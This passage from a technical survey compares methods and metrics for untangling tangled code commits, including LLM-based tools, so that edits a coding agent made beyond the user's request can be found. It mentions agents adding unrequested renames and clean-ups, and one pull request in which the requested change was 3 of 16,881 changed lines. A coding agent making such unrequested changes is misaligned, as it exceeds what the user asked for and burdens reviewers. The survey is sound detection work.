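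The simplest method is to give a model the diff, which lists the patch's deleted and added lines, and ask it to group those lines. Hou and colleagues tested this as a baseline for their more elaborate method. They used DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, and gave it no examples of untangled commits. They tried one prompt that only described the task and another that also said "Let's think step by step". The scores below are changed-statement accuracy on the synthetic C# and Java commits used to test UTango and HD-GNN.

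| Method | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|
| HD-GNN, the best earlier method | 50% | 38% |
| Single prompt | 60% | 59% |
| Single prompt, "step by step" | 61% | 63% |

The plain prompt beat every specialised method in the comparison. The methods were probably not all tested on the same commits, because a trained method needs most of the data for training, while the prompt could be tested on all of it. This difference is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap on Java, though that is less certain for the 10-point gap on C#.

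The model might also have seen the original commits in training. To check, Hou and colleagues built 300 new tangled commits from work developers did after the model's release. The plain prompt scored 57% on the new C# commits and 55% on the Java ones, so memorisation can explain at most a few points of the original scores.

With a score of 60%, two in five changed statements are still in the wrong group. Scores varied by project, from 44% for Humanizer to 68% for CommonMark, both C# libraries.

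In the example patch, the setting in the configuration file and the value that the corrected comparison reads are both timeouts. A language model can use this clue about hunk 2, which the graph methods lacked. The model could also recognise hunk 5 as a rename without a separate refactoring detector. It might still leave the rename with the fix, because a request to group edits by purpose doesn't specify how finely to divide them.

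### How ColaUntangle combines two readings

Hou and colleagues' own method, ColaUntangle, uses three "agents", which are the same language model with different instructions. One worker looks for explicit dependencies, another looks for implicit ones, and a reviewer reconciles their answers.

1. ColaUntangle builds a merged graph of the old and new code, like Flexeme's, and extracts two smaller graphs from it. The explicit context contains only the changed statements, with an arrow between any two that a path connects in the full graph. The implicit context contains the changed statements and their direct neighbours.
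2. The explicit worker receives the diff, the explicit context and the rule that edits linked by data or control dependence often belong together. It proposes groups and explains them.
3. The implicit worker receives the diff, the implicit context and rules for grouping edits that have related meanings, look alike or are all cosmetic. It also proposes groups and explains them.
4. The reviewer combines the proposals into one grouping.
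5. Each worker either accepts the combined grouping or objects, with reasons and an alternative. The reviewer then revises it. This continues until both workers accept or three rounds have passed.

The workers' first proposals conflicted in 49% of the commits, but about three quarters of all consultations ended after one round.

One test commit added two functions, `SetJobParameter` and `CreateJob`, from different original commits. UTango grouped them because its clone detector found them similar, and the single prompt also grouped them. ColaUntangle's implicit worker detected the same similarity, but the explicit worker treated the functions as separate, and the reviewer put them in separate groups.

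The example patch would probably produce the opposite conflict. The explicit worker's rule links the rename in hunk 5 to the fix, as the dependence graphs did. The implicit worker's rules count refactorings and non-functional text changes as cosmetic, so it might group the rename with the reworded log messages in hunk 6. That grouping would be an untangling error, but it would keep both out-of-scope edits separate from the fix. The outcome would depend on which worker's explanation the reviewer followed.

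### What the consultation contributes

ColaUntangle scored 72% on C# and 69% on Java. Hou and colleagues then removed parts of it to see which mattered:

| Version | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72% | 69% |
| No explicit context | 69% | 67% |
| No implicit context | 67% | 65% |
| Neither context | 64% | 65% |
| One model looks for both kinds of dependency, no consultation | 60% | 59% |
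| Explicit worker alone | 58% | 55% |
| Implicit worker alone | 57% | 54% |

Without consultation, the score drops to exactly the plain prompt's score, so telling a single model to consider both kinds of dependency seems not to have helped. Consultation without either graph raised the score by four to six points, and adding the graphs raised it by another four to eight.

It is less clear that the gain comes from having specialised workers, because consultation also gives the model several more attempts at the same commit. The ablations don't include a single model that checks and revises its own answer the same number of times. That comparison would show whether specialisation helps beyond the extra attempts.

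The choice of model made little difference to ColaUntangle's overall accuracy, which was 71% with DeepSeek-V3 and between 67% and 69% when GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B or Claude Sonnet 4 replaced it. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

Hou and colleagues also examined 50 commits whose changes ColaUntangle had grouped incorrectly. It had divided 34 of them too finely and 16 too coarsely. In 17 of the 34, the supposedly single-purpose commit in the test data contained unrelated changes. One commit to Guava, a Java library, edited the comments for one function and changed the signature of another more than 240 lines away. ColaUntangle reasonably separated these edits, but the scoring counted this as a mistake.

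ColaUntangle also made real mistakes. It split an Elasticsearch commit that added more logging to one component, because some of the new messages used the `debug` level and others used `warn`. The three messages in hunk 6 could end up in different groups for the same reason.

Unlike the graph methods, ColaUntangle explains its groups in words. Four experienced developers rated explanations for 25 commits and gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for coherence, usefulness and similarity to their own reasoning. The lowest rating, a 2 for similarity, went to a grouping that separated a bug fix from its tests. This grouping matched the original commits exactly, but the developer thought the fix and its tests belonged together. The developer's view is more useful for a scope check, because putting hunk 4 in a separate group could make a legitimate test look out of scope.

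### How Atomizer groups edits by purpose

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ATOMIZER*, illustrate the limits of graph methods with a commit to shadow-maint, a set of Linux tools for managing user accounts. One edit removes the keyword `const` from the declaration of a variable called `pw`, which stops a compiler warning. Another corrects a mistyped function name. A graph method would join the edits because both involve `pw`, although they fix unrelated mistakes. Atomizer tries to avoid this by inferring why the developer made each edit. It uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and works in four steps:

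1. **Build minimal change subgraphs.** Atomizer finds the statement that each changed line belongs to and joins changed statements that depend on each other. It then adds the few unchanged statements needed to understand them, such as variable declarations.
2. **Infer the purpose of each subgraph.** The prompt asks what changed in the code, how the change affects the program and why the developer made it. The model answers the last question by choosing a category: bug fix, feature, refactoring, performance, documentation, test or other. It then writes a one-line summary.
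3. **Group greedily.** The first subgraph starts a group. Each later one joins an existing group in the same category if the model judges that their purposes match, and otherwise starts a new group. After each addition, the model updates the group's summary.
4. **Review the groups.** A reviewer looks for the largest set of subgraphs in a group that one concrete purpose can explain. That purpose is the group's core intent, and any subgraph that doesn't fit it is an outlier. Atomizer removes the outliers and tries to place each in another group of the same category. If none fits, the outlier gets its own group. The review repeats for up to three rounds.

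In the example patch, the fix depends on the renamed line, so Atomizer's first step would put both in one subgraph before inferring any purpose. No later step divides a subgraph, so they would stay together. Read literally, the rule might also join the two edits to `pw`, although the paper presents them as separate.

The categories create a different problem, because a subgraph can only join a group in its own category. If the model labels hunk 4 as a test and hunk 1 as a bug fix, they can never be in the same group. The same rule would separate a fix from many other supporting edits, including documentation and any preparatory refactoring it needs.

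Removing outliers differs from checking scope because the core intent is whatever explains the largest part of a group, whether or not anyone requested it. In the balatro-rs pull request, the requested removal accounted for only three of the 16,881 lines eventually changed. If that removal had been grouped with the agent's other edits, the reviewer could well have treated it as the outlier.

Atomizer's changed-statement accuracy on the C# commits was 57.0%, compared with 50.5% for HD-GNN. On Java it was ahead of HD-GNN by an average of more than 5.5 points. It also coped better with large commits, measured by the number of nodes in the code graph:

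| Nodes in the graph | Commits | HD-GNN | Atomizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 605 | 53.7% | 59.6% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 385 | 49.3% | 58.2% |
| 2,000 to 7,000 | 513 | 46.5% | 58.5% |
| Over 7,000 | 109 | 41.4% | 57.6% |

Zhu, Tian and colleagues attribute the steadier results to the first step, which removes most of the irrelevant code from the model's input. Their ablations support this. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when Atomizer used raw diffs instead of subgraphs, 49.8% when the summary prompt left out the what-how-why questions, and 51.2% without the reviewer. However, a one-line fix in a long file also has a graph with many nodes, so a large graph doesn't necessarily mean a large edit.

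Merged commits may not be representative, so the researchers also tested Atomizer on a smaller set of commits that expert developers had annotated for Fan and colleagues' work on HD-GNN. Atomizer scored 61.6% on the C# commits and 64.7% on the Java ones, compared with 43.4% and 48.9% for HD-GNN.

### Why the two scores can't be ranked

On the C# commits, ColaUntangle scored 72% and Atomizer scored 57.0%, but the two papers do not appear to have used the same test commits, and neither tested the other's method. Although both report about 50% for HD-GNN, these scores do not establish that ColaUntangle is far better than Atomizer, or that Atomizer's four steps are worse than Hou and colleagues' single prompt, which scored 60%.

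Zhu, Tian and colleagues describe testing on the newest 10% of each project's commits. Hou and colleagues mention no such split and say they evaluated on all 1,612 C# commits. The choice of commits seems to matter even within the Atomizer paper, where the table of results by size adds up to all 1,612 commits, yet every row is above the overall score of 57.0%.

The difference in models can't account for the gap between Atomizer and ColaUntangle. With DeepSeek-V3, Atomizer scored 56.4% and ColaUntangle scored 72%. ColaUntangle still scored 68% with GPT-4o. The definition of a changed statement may explain a little of the gap, since Hou and colleagues include comments and ColaUntangle's score falls to 70% without them. A fair ranking would require running both methods on the same commits with the same scoring program.

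### Cost per commit

Both methods cost a few cents per commit and take about a minute:

| Method and model | Cost, C# / Java | Seconds, C# / Java |
|---|---|---|
| ColaUntangle, DeepSeek-V3 | $0.029 on average | 72 on average |
| Atomizer, DeepSeek-V3 | $0.026 / $0.032 | 55 / 69 |
| Atomizer, Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.047 / $0.059 | 61 / 78 |
| Atomizer, GPT-4o | $0.053 / $0.064 | 48 / 63 |

The ColaUntangle figure is based on a reported cost of $2.92 per 100 commits. The paper also gives $2.92 as the cost of a single commit, but this must be a mistake, and Atomizer's cost with the same model supports the lower figure. In Atomizer, inferring purposes uses 72% of the tokens. Zhu, Tian and colleagues suggest using a cheaper graph method for simple commits and a language model only for the rest, but this would require a reliable way to recognise the simple ones.

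At these prices, a project could check every patch that an agent submits. The delay is also similar to Flexeme's.

A coding agent can also do this work itself. Lin and colleagues had agents turn merged patches back into a series of commits, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) deals directly with untangling for such agents. An agent can look up code that a fixed prompt leaves out, but this costs more. *Agentic Repository Mining* (Härtel, 2026) compared single prompts with agents on four classification tasks, using models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large 3. The agents cost 1.2 to 3.2 times as much, and neither approach was clearly more accurate overall. The agents' main advantage was that they never ran out of room for a large input, whereas most of the single prompts' failures happened because the input didn't fit.

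One of Härtel's tasks was to classify lines that Herbold's labellers had examined, which comes close to checking scope line by line. But the sample of 212 lines contained only one refactoring, and most of the rest were tests, fixes, documentation or lines the labellers had disagreed on. The sample is therefore very weak evidence of how well models recognise the unrequested clean-ups that agents often add.

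### What the commit message adds

ColaUntangle and Atomizer work from the code alone. In *LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets*, Opu, Wang and Chowdhury (2025) tested how much a model's detection of tangled changes improves when it is also given a statement of the commit's purpose. Their detector examines the change to one Java method at a time and decides whether it is part of a bug fix. A method change is tangled if it appears in a bug-fixing commit but does not contribute to the fix.

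Their data set contains 1,764 changes from three sources:

| Source | Changes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bug-fixing commits that changed only one method | 730 | Fix |
| Methods at least two years old that no bug-fixing commit had ever touched | 727 | Not a fix |
| Bug-fixing commits that changed several methods, labelled by hand | 307 | 166 fix, 141 not a fix |

The prompts asked the model to act as a reviewer and answer with one of the two labels. Some included the commit message, some included one example of each label, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scores below are for the "fix" label.

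| Model and input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, diff only | 0.660 | 0.860 | 0.747 |
| GPT-4o, diff only | 0.654 | 0.831 | 0.732 |
| GPT-4o, diff and message | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.877 |
| GPT-4o, diff, message, examples and reasoning | 0.871 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, diff and message | 0.717 | 0.988 | 0.831 |

The best diff-only F1 score, 0.747, is not far above the 0.67 that a program would get by always answering "fix", since about half of the changes are fixes. For detecting out-of-scope edits, the share of unrelated changes that a model recognised is more useful than F1. The published figures imply that GPT-4o recognised about 55% of them from the diff alone and about 86% with the message. Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised only about 60% with the message, because it labelled so many changes as fixes.

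Opu and colleagues' dataset probably exaggerates how much the commit message helps. For the 1,457 automatically labelled changes, the label depends on whether the commit was a bug fix, which the message often states. A model could classify many of these correctly without looking at the code. Only the 307 hand-labelled changes, 17% of the data, require the model to compare the code with the message.

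One of the harder cases resembles hunk 5. In a commit to PMD, a tool that checks Java code for likely mistakes, the developer described the change as a fix for false alarms about static fields, but in one method had only renamed a variable from `occurance` to `occ`. When the prompt included the commit message but didn't ask for reasoning, the model labelled the rename as part of the fix. When the prompt also asked for reasoning, the model's output correctly stated that the rename could not affect the reported bug. But asking for reasoning didn't help in general. In prompts without examples, it lowered GPT-4o's F1 from 0.877 to 0.846.

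Opu and colleagues also used a Gemini embedding model to turn each diff and message into a list of 768 numbers, then trained a small neural network to classify the changes from those numbers. The network reached an F1 of 0.902 on a held-out fifth of the data. When they tested it on each change in turn after training it on all the others, F1 was 0.906. Some of its advantage over prompting may come from patterns specific to this data set, since the researchers collected and labelled the training and test changes in the same way.

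Even a perfect version of this detector would miss the rename in the example patch. The detector gives each function a single label, and hunks 1, 3 and 5 are all in one function, so the rename would get the same label as the fix.

A commit message can also describe changes that the user never requested. If an agent writes "Fix timeout and rename variable" after finishing, the rename matches the message even though no user asked for it. The models in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* instead compare a pull request with the issue itself, and can classify the pull request as containing unrelated changes.

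### Naming the kinds of change in a patch

A model can also name the kinds of work in a patch without grouping the edits. *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* uses seven labels: feature, fix, refactoring, documentation, test, build, and continuous integration (the automatic building and testing of new code). The researchers made 1,750 commits, each from one to five real commits with different labels. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model small enough to run on a single workstation, on 1,400 of them. They then tested it and GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on the other 350.

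The measure is Hamming loss, the share of the seven yes-or-no label decisions that the model got wrong.

| Kinds of change in the commit | GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| All | 0.16 | 0.10 |

A loss of 0.10 means about 0.7 wrong labels per commit. The commit message helped here too, as the fine-tuned model's loss was 0.15 without it. The researchers warn that file paths alone often reveal tests, documentation and build changes, so the averages may overstate how well the model recognises a change's purpose.

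If the request is to fix a bug and the model's labels include "refactoring", a reviewer knows to look for a refactoring. The labels don't show where the refactoring is, and a reviewer can't use them to tell the requested bug fix from an unrequested second one. For the example patch, a correct answer would probably include "fix", "test" and "refactoring", but no label obviously fits the reworded log messages.

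Labeling individual hunks would narrow the search for out-of-scope edits. In *Beyond Summaries*, Weiss, Sosnovich and colleagues (2026) had language models label each hunk by the kind of edit, such as a rename, a move or a change in logic. A second prompt then linked related hunks, such as a renamed variable's declaration and the places that use it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from late 2025, did best, with an average precision of 81% and recall of 84%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 76% and 79%.

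These results depended on how much of the patch the model was given at once. Gemini's precision was 81% when it labelled one file at a time, but 64% with single hunks and 68% with the whole patch. Putting a large patch in one prompt may therefore not be the best way to find small edits in it.

Gemini identified every rename in the test when it worked one file at a time, so it would have a good chance of finding hunk 5. The test had only 95 hunks from 13 patches, and the researchers had made up seven of the patches. Unlike RefactoringMiner, the method needs only a prompt to handle another language or a new kind of edit.

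## What the accuracy figures measure

Published scores for the same untangling tool can differ widely. Flexeme scores about 80% by one measure and about 33% by another on the same set of commits. To interpret these scores, a reader needs to know what the researchers counted, how they matched the tool's groups with the correct ones, and where the correct groups came from.

### Matching groups before counting

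An untangling method returns unnamed groups, so the scoring program must match each predicted group to a reference group. Pârțachi and colleagues illustrate this with five statements. The reference labels are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and the tool's labels are 2, 0, 0, 1, 1, so the two groupings are identical even though none of the labels match.

They solve this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of groups with the largest total overlap. Accuracy is then the share of statements that fall within that overlap:

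accuracy = (1/*n*) max Σᵢ |*P*ᵢ ∩ *R*ᵢ|

Here *n* is the number of statements, *P*ᵢ is a predicted group, *R*ᵢ is the reference group paired with it, and the maximum is over all possible pairings. If a method returns more groups than the reference contains, the extra groups are unpaired, and every statement in them counts as wrong.

In the example patch, the reference puts hunks 1 to 4 in one group and hunks 5 and 6 in separate groups. Suppose a method groups hunks 1 to 5 together and leaves hunk 6 alone. The best pairing matches the large group with the fix and hunk 6 with itself, so five of the six hunks are right and the accuracy is 83%. But the method has separated only one of the two out-of-scope edits from the fix, since the rename in hunk 5 is still grouped with it.

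### Changed statements and all statements

Researchers apply this calculation to two different sets of statements:

changed-statement accuracy = changed statements in the right group / all changed statements

all-statement accuracy = statements in the right group / all statements in the graph

Accuracy on all statements includes the unchanged code around the edits, which nobody needs to untangle. Zhu, Tian and colleagues give the example of a commit with 95 unchanged statements and 5 changed ones. A method that gets all the unchanged statements and three of the changed ones right scores 60% on changed statements and 98% on all statements.

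The same thing happens with the example patch if each of its six hunks is one statement and there are 94 unchanged statements around them. Over all statements, the method that leaves the rename with the fix scores 99%, and a method that puts all six hunks in one group, separating nothing, scores 98%. On changed statements alone, they score 83% and 67%.

### Counting pairs of edits

The adjusted Rand index (ARI), which Lin and colleagues use in AtomicCommitBench, avoids matching groups by counting pairs of edits. Let *N* be the number of pairs in the patch. Of these, *p* pairs share a predicted group, *r* pairs share a reference group and *b* pairs share a group in both. Then:

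ARI = (*b* − *pr*/*N*) / ((*p* + *r*)/2 − *pr*/*N*)

The term *pr*/*N* is the expected value of *b* for a random grouping with the same group sizes. Identical groupings score 1, random ones average 0, and those worse than chance score below 0.

For the method that groups hunks 1 to 5, *N* is 15, *p* is 10, and both *r* and *b* are 6. By chance, 4 shared pairs would be expected, so the ARI is (6 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.50. If the reference had put the two out-of-scope edits in a single group, *r* would be 7 and the ARI would fall to about 0.35, even though the method's output and its 83% accuracy would be unchanged.

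The table compares four possible outputs for the example patch, using the three-group reference.

| Output | Accuracy | ARI | Out-of-scope edits separated from the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunks 1 to 5 together, 6 alone | 83% | 0.50 | 1 of 2 |
| Hunks 1 and 3 together, all others alone | 67% | 0.19 | 2 of 2 |
| All six together | 67% | 0.00 | 0 of 2 |
| One group per file | 50% | −0.06 | 1 of 2 |

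Only the second output separates both unrequested edits from the fix, yet it scores well below the first on both measures. Its scores are lower because it splits the fix, the configuration change and the test into three groups, which a reviewer can correct by accepting all three. Neither measure distinguishes this kind of mistake from grouping a rename with a bug fix, where a reviewer may miss it.

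Some studies use the plain Rand index, which is the share of pairs on which two groupings agree, with no correction for chance. It gives much higher numbers than the ARI. For the example patch, a grouping that puts every hunk in its own group has a Rand index of 0.60 and an ARI of 0.

### The published scores side by side

Most methods in the earlier sections have scores on the same synthetic C# and Java commits. In the table, the Atomizer figures come from Zhu, Tian and colleagues, and the rest come from Hou and colleagues. Atomizer's tests probably used different commits, so its row is not directly comparable with the others.

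| Method | C#, changed statements | C#, all statements | Java, changed statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits in one group | Not reported | Not reported | 17% |
| One group per file | Not reported | Not reported | 24% |
| ClusterChanges (rewritten) | 7% | 13% | 17% |
| Herzig and Zeller | 28% | 66% | 23% |
| SmartCommit | Not reported | Not reported | 30% |
| Flexeme | 34% | 83% | Not reported |
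| Herzig and Zeller's voters on the merged graph | 35% | 84% | Not reported |
| UTango | 46% | 90% | 34% |
| HD-GNN | 50% | 90% | 38% |
| Single prompt | 60% | 90% | 59% |
| ColaUntangle | 72% | 93% | 69% |
| Atomizer | 57.0% | 96.7% | Only in a chart |

Zhu, Tian and colleagues' own figures for Flexeme are close to those in the table, at 33.0% for changed statements and 78.2% for all statements. Flexeme therefore puts about two in three changed statements in the wrong group, though a reader who knows only the 81% from the original Flexeme paper might expect about one in five. ColaUntangle's changed-statement accuracy is more than twice Flexeme's, but its all-statement accuracy is only ten percentage points higher.

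The two measures are easy to confuse. *Evaluating Untangling Tools* describes Flexeme's 81% as accuracy over changed nodes, but the formula in the Flexeme paper divides by the number of all nodes in the graph. Not all methods automatically label unchanged statements correctly. The rewritten ClusterChanges scores only 13% over all statements, so it must also have mislabelled most of the unchanged code.

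Even the changed-statement scores are hard to take at face value, because some are lower than a rule that puts every edit in one group would get. Of the 1,612 C# commits, 1,373 mix two concerns and 239 mix three. If groups are matched to concerns in the way that gives the highest score, this rule always gets the largest concern right. That concern contains at least half the changed statements in a commit with two concerns and at least a third in a commit with three, so the rule would average at least 47% across the commits, which is more than Flexeme or UTango scored.

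A method that splits commits too finely can score less than this. But Pârțachi and colleagues gave Herzig and Zeller's algorithm the correct number of groups in advance. When two groups are matched with two concerns in the best way, at least half the statements must be right, but the algorithm's published score is 28%. Later researchers may have run it without the number of groups, matched the groups differently, or counted statements that the tool left unlabelled. Hou and colleagues and Zhu, Tian and colleagues define the measure but don't describe the matching, so the cause is unclear. Their C# tables also omit the one-group rule, whose score would have exposed the problem.

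The one-group rule scores 17% on the Java set. With the best matching, a score that low is possible only if the average test commit mixes about six concerns or more. *UTANGO*, which introduced the set, gives a range of 2 to 32 concerns per commit, but tangled commits by human developers rarely mix more than three. The Java set is therefore either far more tangled than ordinary work or scored in a way that the papers do not explain.

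### How researchers make tangled commits

The C# and Java commits are synthetic because merging existing commits supplies the correct groups automatically. To make the C# set, Pârțachi and colleagues used Herzig and Zeller's rules to choose which commits to merge. They then applied the later commits on top of the first with `git cherry-pick`, a command that copies a commit's changes onto another version of the code. Each changed line kept a label for the commit it came from. A later commit can overwrite an earlier one's lines, so they also checked how many of the original concerns had survived.

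This procedure assumes that each original commit has one purpose. Pârțachi and colleagues examined 30 of them for up to five minutes each and judged 27 to be single-purpose. In two of the other three, the extra work was in comments, which Flexeme does not analyse. But Hou and colleagues sampled ordinary commits from two of the same projects and judged 32% in Lean and 36% in Nancy to be tangled. Pârțachi and colleagues had already filtered out many suspicious commits, which probably explains much of the difference. Some of it may come from how strictly each team defined a single purpose.

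The procedure also treats separate commits as having separate purposes. In one of Hou and colleagues' test cases, one commit removed a registration statement and another put it back in the same place, inside a condition. ColaUntangle grouped the two edits as a single change that made the registration conditional, which is sensible, but the scoring counted it as an error. In another case, two commits made nearly identical changes to the same kind of function in different files.

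Hou and colleagues examined 50 errors and found 16 such cases, in addition to the 17 in which a supposedly single-purpose commit contained unrelated changes. The reference grouping is therefore open to dispute in up to 33 of the 50 errors.

Merged commits can also be too easy to untangle. Lin and colleagues measured this by comparing natural patches, which combined consecutive commits by one author, with synthetic patches, which combined the same number of commits, each from a different stretch of work. They ran both kinds through a simple program that groups hunks by the similarity of their file paths and wording, and gave it the correct number of groups each time.

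The program's ARI averaged 0.333 higher on the synthetic patches than on the natural ones. In random pairs of one synthetic and one natural patch, the synthetic patch scores higher 43 percentage points more often than the natural one. Lin and colleagues explain that commits from different stretches of work usually differ in files, names and topics, while consecutive commits often share files and helper code.

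The gap of 0.333 probably overstates how easy the C# and Java sets are. The procedure used to build them favours nearby commits by the same developer, so they are more like Lin and colleagues' natural patches than the synthetic ones. The measurement also covers only one simple program, and a method that relies less on wording might show a smaller gap.

Both kinds of patch, including the natural ones, are made from separate commits, so neither contains a change that a developer actually tangled. A commit assumed to have a single purpose may hide a clean-up alongside a fix. This can mislead a classifier in training, and it distorts both kinds of test, because a method that separates the clean-up from the fix is scored lower.

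### AtomicCommitBench

AtomicCommitBench, which Lin and colleagues built from natural patches, is the closest of these tests to untangling a coding agent's edits. It draws on ten well-known Python projects, including pytest, pydantic and Flask. Lin and colleagues looked for runs of two to eight commits by the same author, with no more than 48 hours between neighbouring commits. They excluded runs that contained merge commits or automated commits, changed only documentation, or changed fewer than 20 or more than 2,000 lines. They sampled 800 of the remaining 2,558 runs and squashed each into a single patch. The median patch has 12 hunks in six files.

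Each method receives the patch and the code before the patch, but not the project's history. It has to assign every hunk to a commit, decide how many commits to make, and put them in order. Lin and colleagues first check whether the commits can be applied one after another without conflicts. Every method except random grouping nearly always passes, so this check does little to separate good groupings from bad ones. The ARI varies much more between methods. The table also gives containment, a measure based on tests.

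| Method | ARI, all 800 patches | Containment, 151 patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 0.459 | 0.917 |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.425 | 0.871 |
| One group per file | 0.340 | Not reported |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 0.306 | 0.827 |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 0.288 | 0.780 |
| The developers' own commits | 1 by definition | 0.922 |

The gap between agents was wider on harder patches, which had more commits and larger changes. On the hardest fifth of the sample, GPT-5.4 still scored 0.414, while Kimi fell to 0.120. Some agents also failed to follow the instruction to assign every hunk exactly once. Kimi complied in only 550 of the 800 patches, compared with 798 for GPT-5.4. The scoring program repaired faulty answers by putting missing hunks in a final commit and deleting duplicates, which somewhat inflated the weaker agents' scores.

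The agents repeatedly made the mistake of grouping unrelated hunks because they were in the same file, or of attaching tests and helper edits to whichever change was nearest. When Lin and colleagues gave the agents hints about dependencies and the role of each hunk, MiniMax's ARI rose to 0.381 and Kimi's to 0.337. The two stronger agents did not improve significantly. All four models are older than the best current ones, so current agents may well score higher.

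Containment is based on test results, so it does not depend on the developers' grouping. Lin and colleagues select the tests that the patch modified and that pass on the finished code. They then undo one predicted commit at a time, leaving the others in place, and rerun the tests. Containment is the share of failing tests that fail for only one of the undone commits. If a method splits one piece of work between two commits, undoing either may break the same test, which lowers containment. The measure works only when the tests run and at least one fails after a commit is undone, which left 151 patches.

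A method could score perfectly by putting everything in one commit, because every failure would then have the same cause. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the share of tests that break, which was 9.4% for the single commit and 4.3% for GPT-5.4's groupings.

Containment ranks the four agents in the same order as ARI, which is reassuring, but it can penalise a correct separation. In the example patch, suppose a method gives the rename in hunk 5 its own commit. Undoing that commit leaves the comparison using `elapsed`, which no longer exists, so any test that calls the function fails. Undoing only the fix restores a comparison that uses `t`, which doesn't exist either, so the same test fails. Because undoing either commit causes the failure, it counts as uncontained. If the rename stays with the fix, undoing both restores the old working code. A method therefore scores better on containment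 if it leaves this out-of-scope edit with the fix. The score would probably not depend on where a method puts the log message changes in hunk 6, because a test is unlikely to check their wording.

### Commits that people untangled by hand

*Evaluating Untangling Tools* uses bug fixes from Defects4J, a collection whose creators had manually reduced each fix to a minimal patch. Using these patches as the reference comes closer to a scope check than using merged commits, because they separate what the fix needs from everything else the developer changed. The collection has 835 fixes from 17 projects, and the researchers tested the tools on 809 of them, leaving out 26 that SmartCommit could not process. Since the reference has only two groups, they merged all predicted groups that contained no part of the fix, so splitting the unrelated changes further did not lower a tool's score.

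The scores below are Rand indexes over changed lines.

| Method | Median, code only | Mean, code only | Including comments and other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group per file | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SmartCommit | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Flexeme (rewritten for Java) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The many single-purpose fixes raise the medians. SmartCommit and the file rule have nearly equal means. SmartCommit's 0.73 with comments and other files is within the range of 71% to 84% that its developers measured on synthetic commits, so its accuracy does not drop sharply on real ones. The 0.89 is not comparable with SmartCommit's 30% on the Java set, because the measure, the commits and the typical number of concerns all differ.

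Flexeme's result is weak evidence about the original tool. The researchers had to rewrite it for Java, and their version averaged 0.50 on new synthetic Java commits, compared with the original's 0.81 on C#. Fixing two faults didn't improve it much. The rewritten tool also crashed on 85 fixes and found no grouping for another 44, which the researchers scored as a single group.

The researchers also read the output for ten of the fixes. In eight, the bug fix shared a hunk with other changes, and SmartCommit cannot divide a hunk. Both tools did badly when the fix changed a condition and the code under that condition contained unrelated edits.

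In some fixes, a single line served two purposes. For example, one fix changed `str.substring(0, str.length() - 1)` to `str.substring(1, length - 1)`. Replacing 0 with 1 fixes the bug, and replacing `str.length()` with `length` is refactoring. About 19% of the 809 fixes contained such a line, and 35% contained a hunk that mixed the fix with something else. A tool that assigns whole hunks to groups cannot fully untangle these fixes.

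The other hand-checked test uses the commits that experts annotated for *Detect Hidden Dependency to Untangle Commits*. Zhu, Tian and colleagues reused these commits to evaluate Atomizer.

| Method | C#, changed statements | Java, changed statements | C#, all statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClusterChanges | 9.2% | 35.7% | 51.4% |
| UTango | 38.6% | 37.9% | 74.1% |
| HD-GNN | 43.4% | 48.9% | 81.3% |
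| Atomizer | 61.6% | 64.7% | 94.5% |

According to the paper's table, the 94.5% is the all-statement accuracy on the C# commits, though the text presents it as a separate result on real-world data.

On real C# commits, UTango and HD-GNN each scored about seven points lower than on synthetic ones, while Atomizer scored almost five points higher. On real Java commits, UTango and HD-GNN both scored higher than in Hou and colleagues' synthetic comparison. The synthetic Java commits can mix up to 32 concerns, so the real ones may have had fewer concerns to separate. Difficulty depends on how many concerns a commit has and how closely they are interwoven, and these results don't support a rule that real commits are always harder.

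### Where people disagree

Manual labels have limits too. Herbold and colleagues studied bug fixes line by line and found that about 11% of lines were hard to label and led to active disagreement. With labels like these, part of the difference between a score of 85% and a score of 95% could depend on whose labels were used.

The disagreement matters more for scope than one might expect from the 11% figure. The lines that most resemble out-of-scope edits are refactorings and unrelated improvements, and in Herbold and colleagues' data, lines with no agreed label outnumber them by more than six to one. Discarding the lines with no agreed label would remove many of the hardest cases from a test, but counting them all as unrelated would mean that people could not agree on most of the "unrelated" lines.

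People also disagree about how finely to divide a change. Lin and colleagues point out that one developer may keep a small clean-up with the bug fix that prompted it, while another may separate them. They therefore use ARI to compare methods over a whole data set, not to judge whether a method handled a particular patch correctly.

### Whether the scores can still rank methods

An imperfect reference can still show which of two methods is better, as long as its errors affect both about equally. Lin and colleagues tested this by scoring each agent against the other agents' groupings instead of the developers'. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 stayed ahead of MiniMax and Kimi whichever grouping was the reference. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 also agreed with each other (0.591) more than either did with the developers. Agents may share habits that developers don't have, so their agreement is weak evidence that a grouping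 is right.

The four methods tested on the expert-annotated commits also keep the same order there, from worst to best: ClusterChanges, UTango, HD-GNN and Atomizer. Smaller differences in accuracy are less dependable. For example, SmartCommit beat the file rule by six points on synthetic Java commits but did slightly worse than it on real bug fixes.

The rankings are useful for choosing between methods whose scores are far apart, if the goal is to divide commits the way developers do. They are less reliable for choosing a method to find unrequested edits, because a method can gain several points by keeping large features in one piece without getting any better at separating a one-line rename from the fix beside it.

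## Comparing each group of edits with the request

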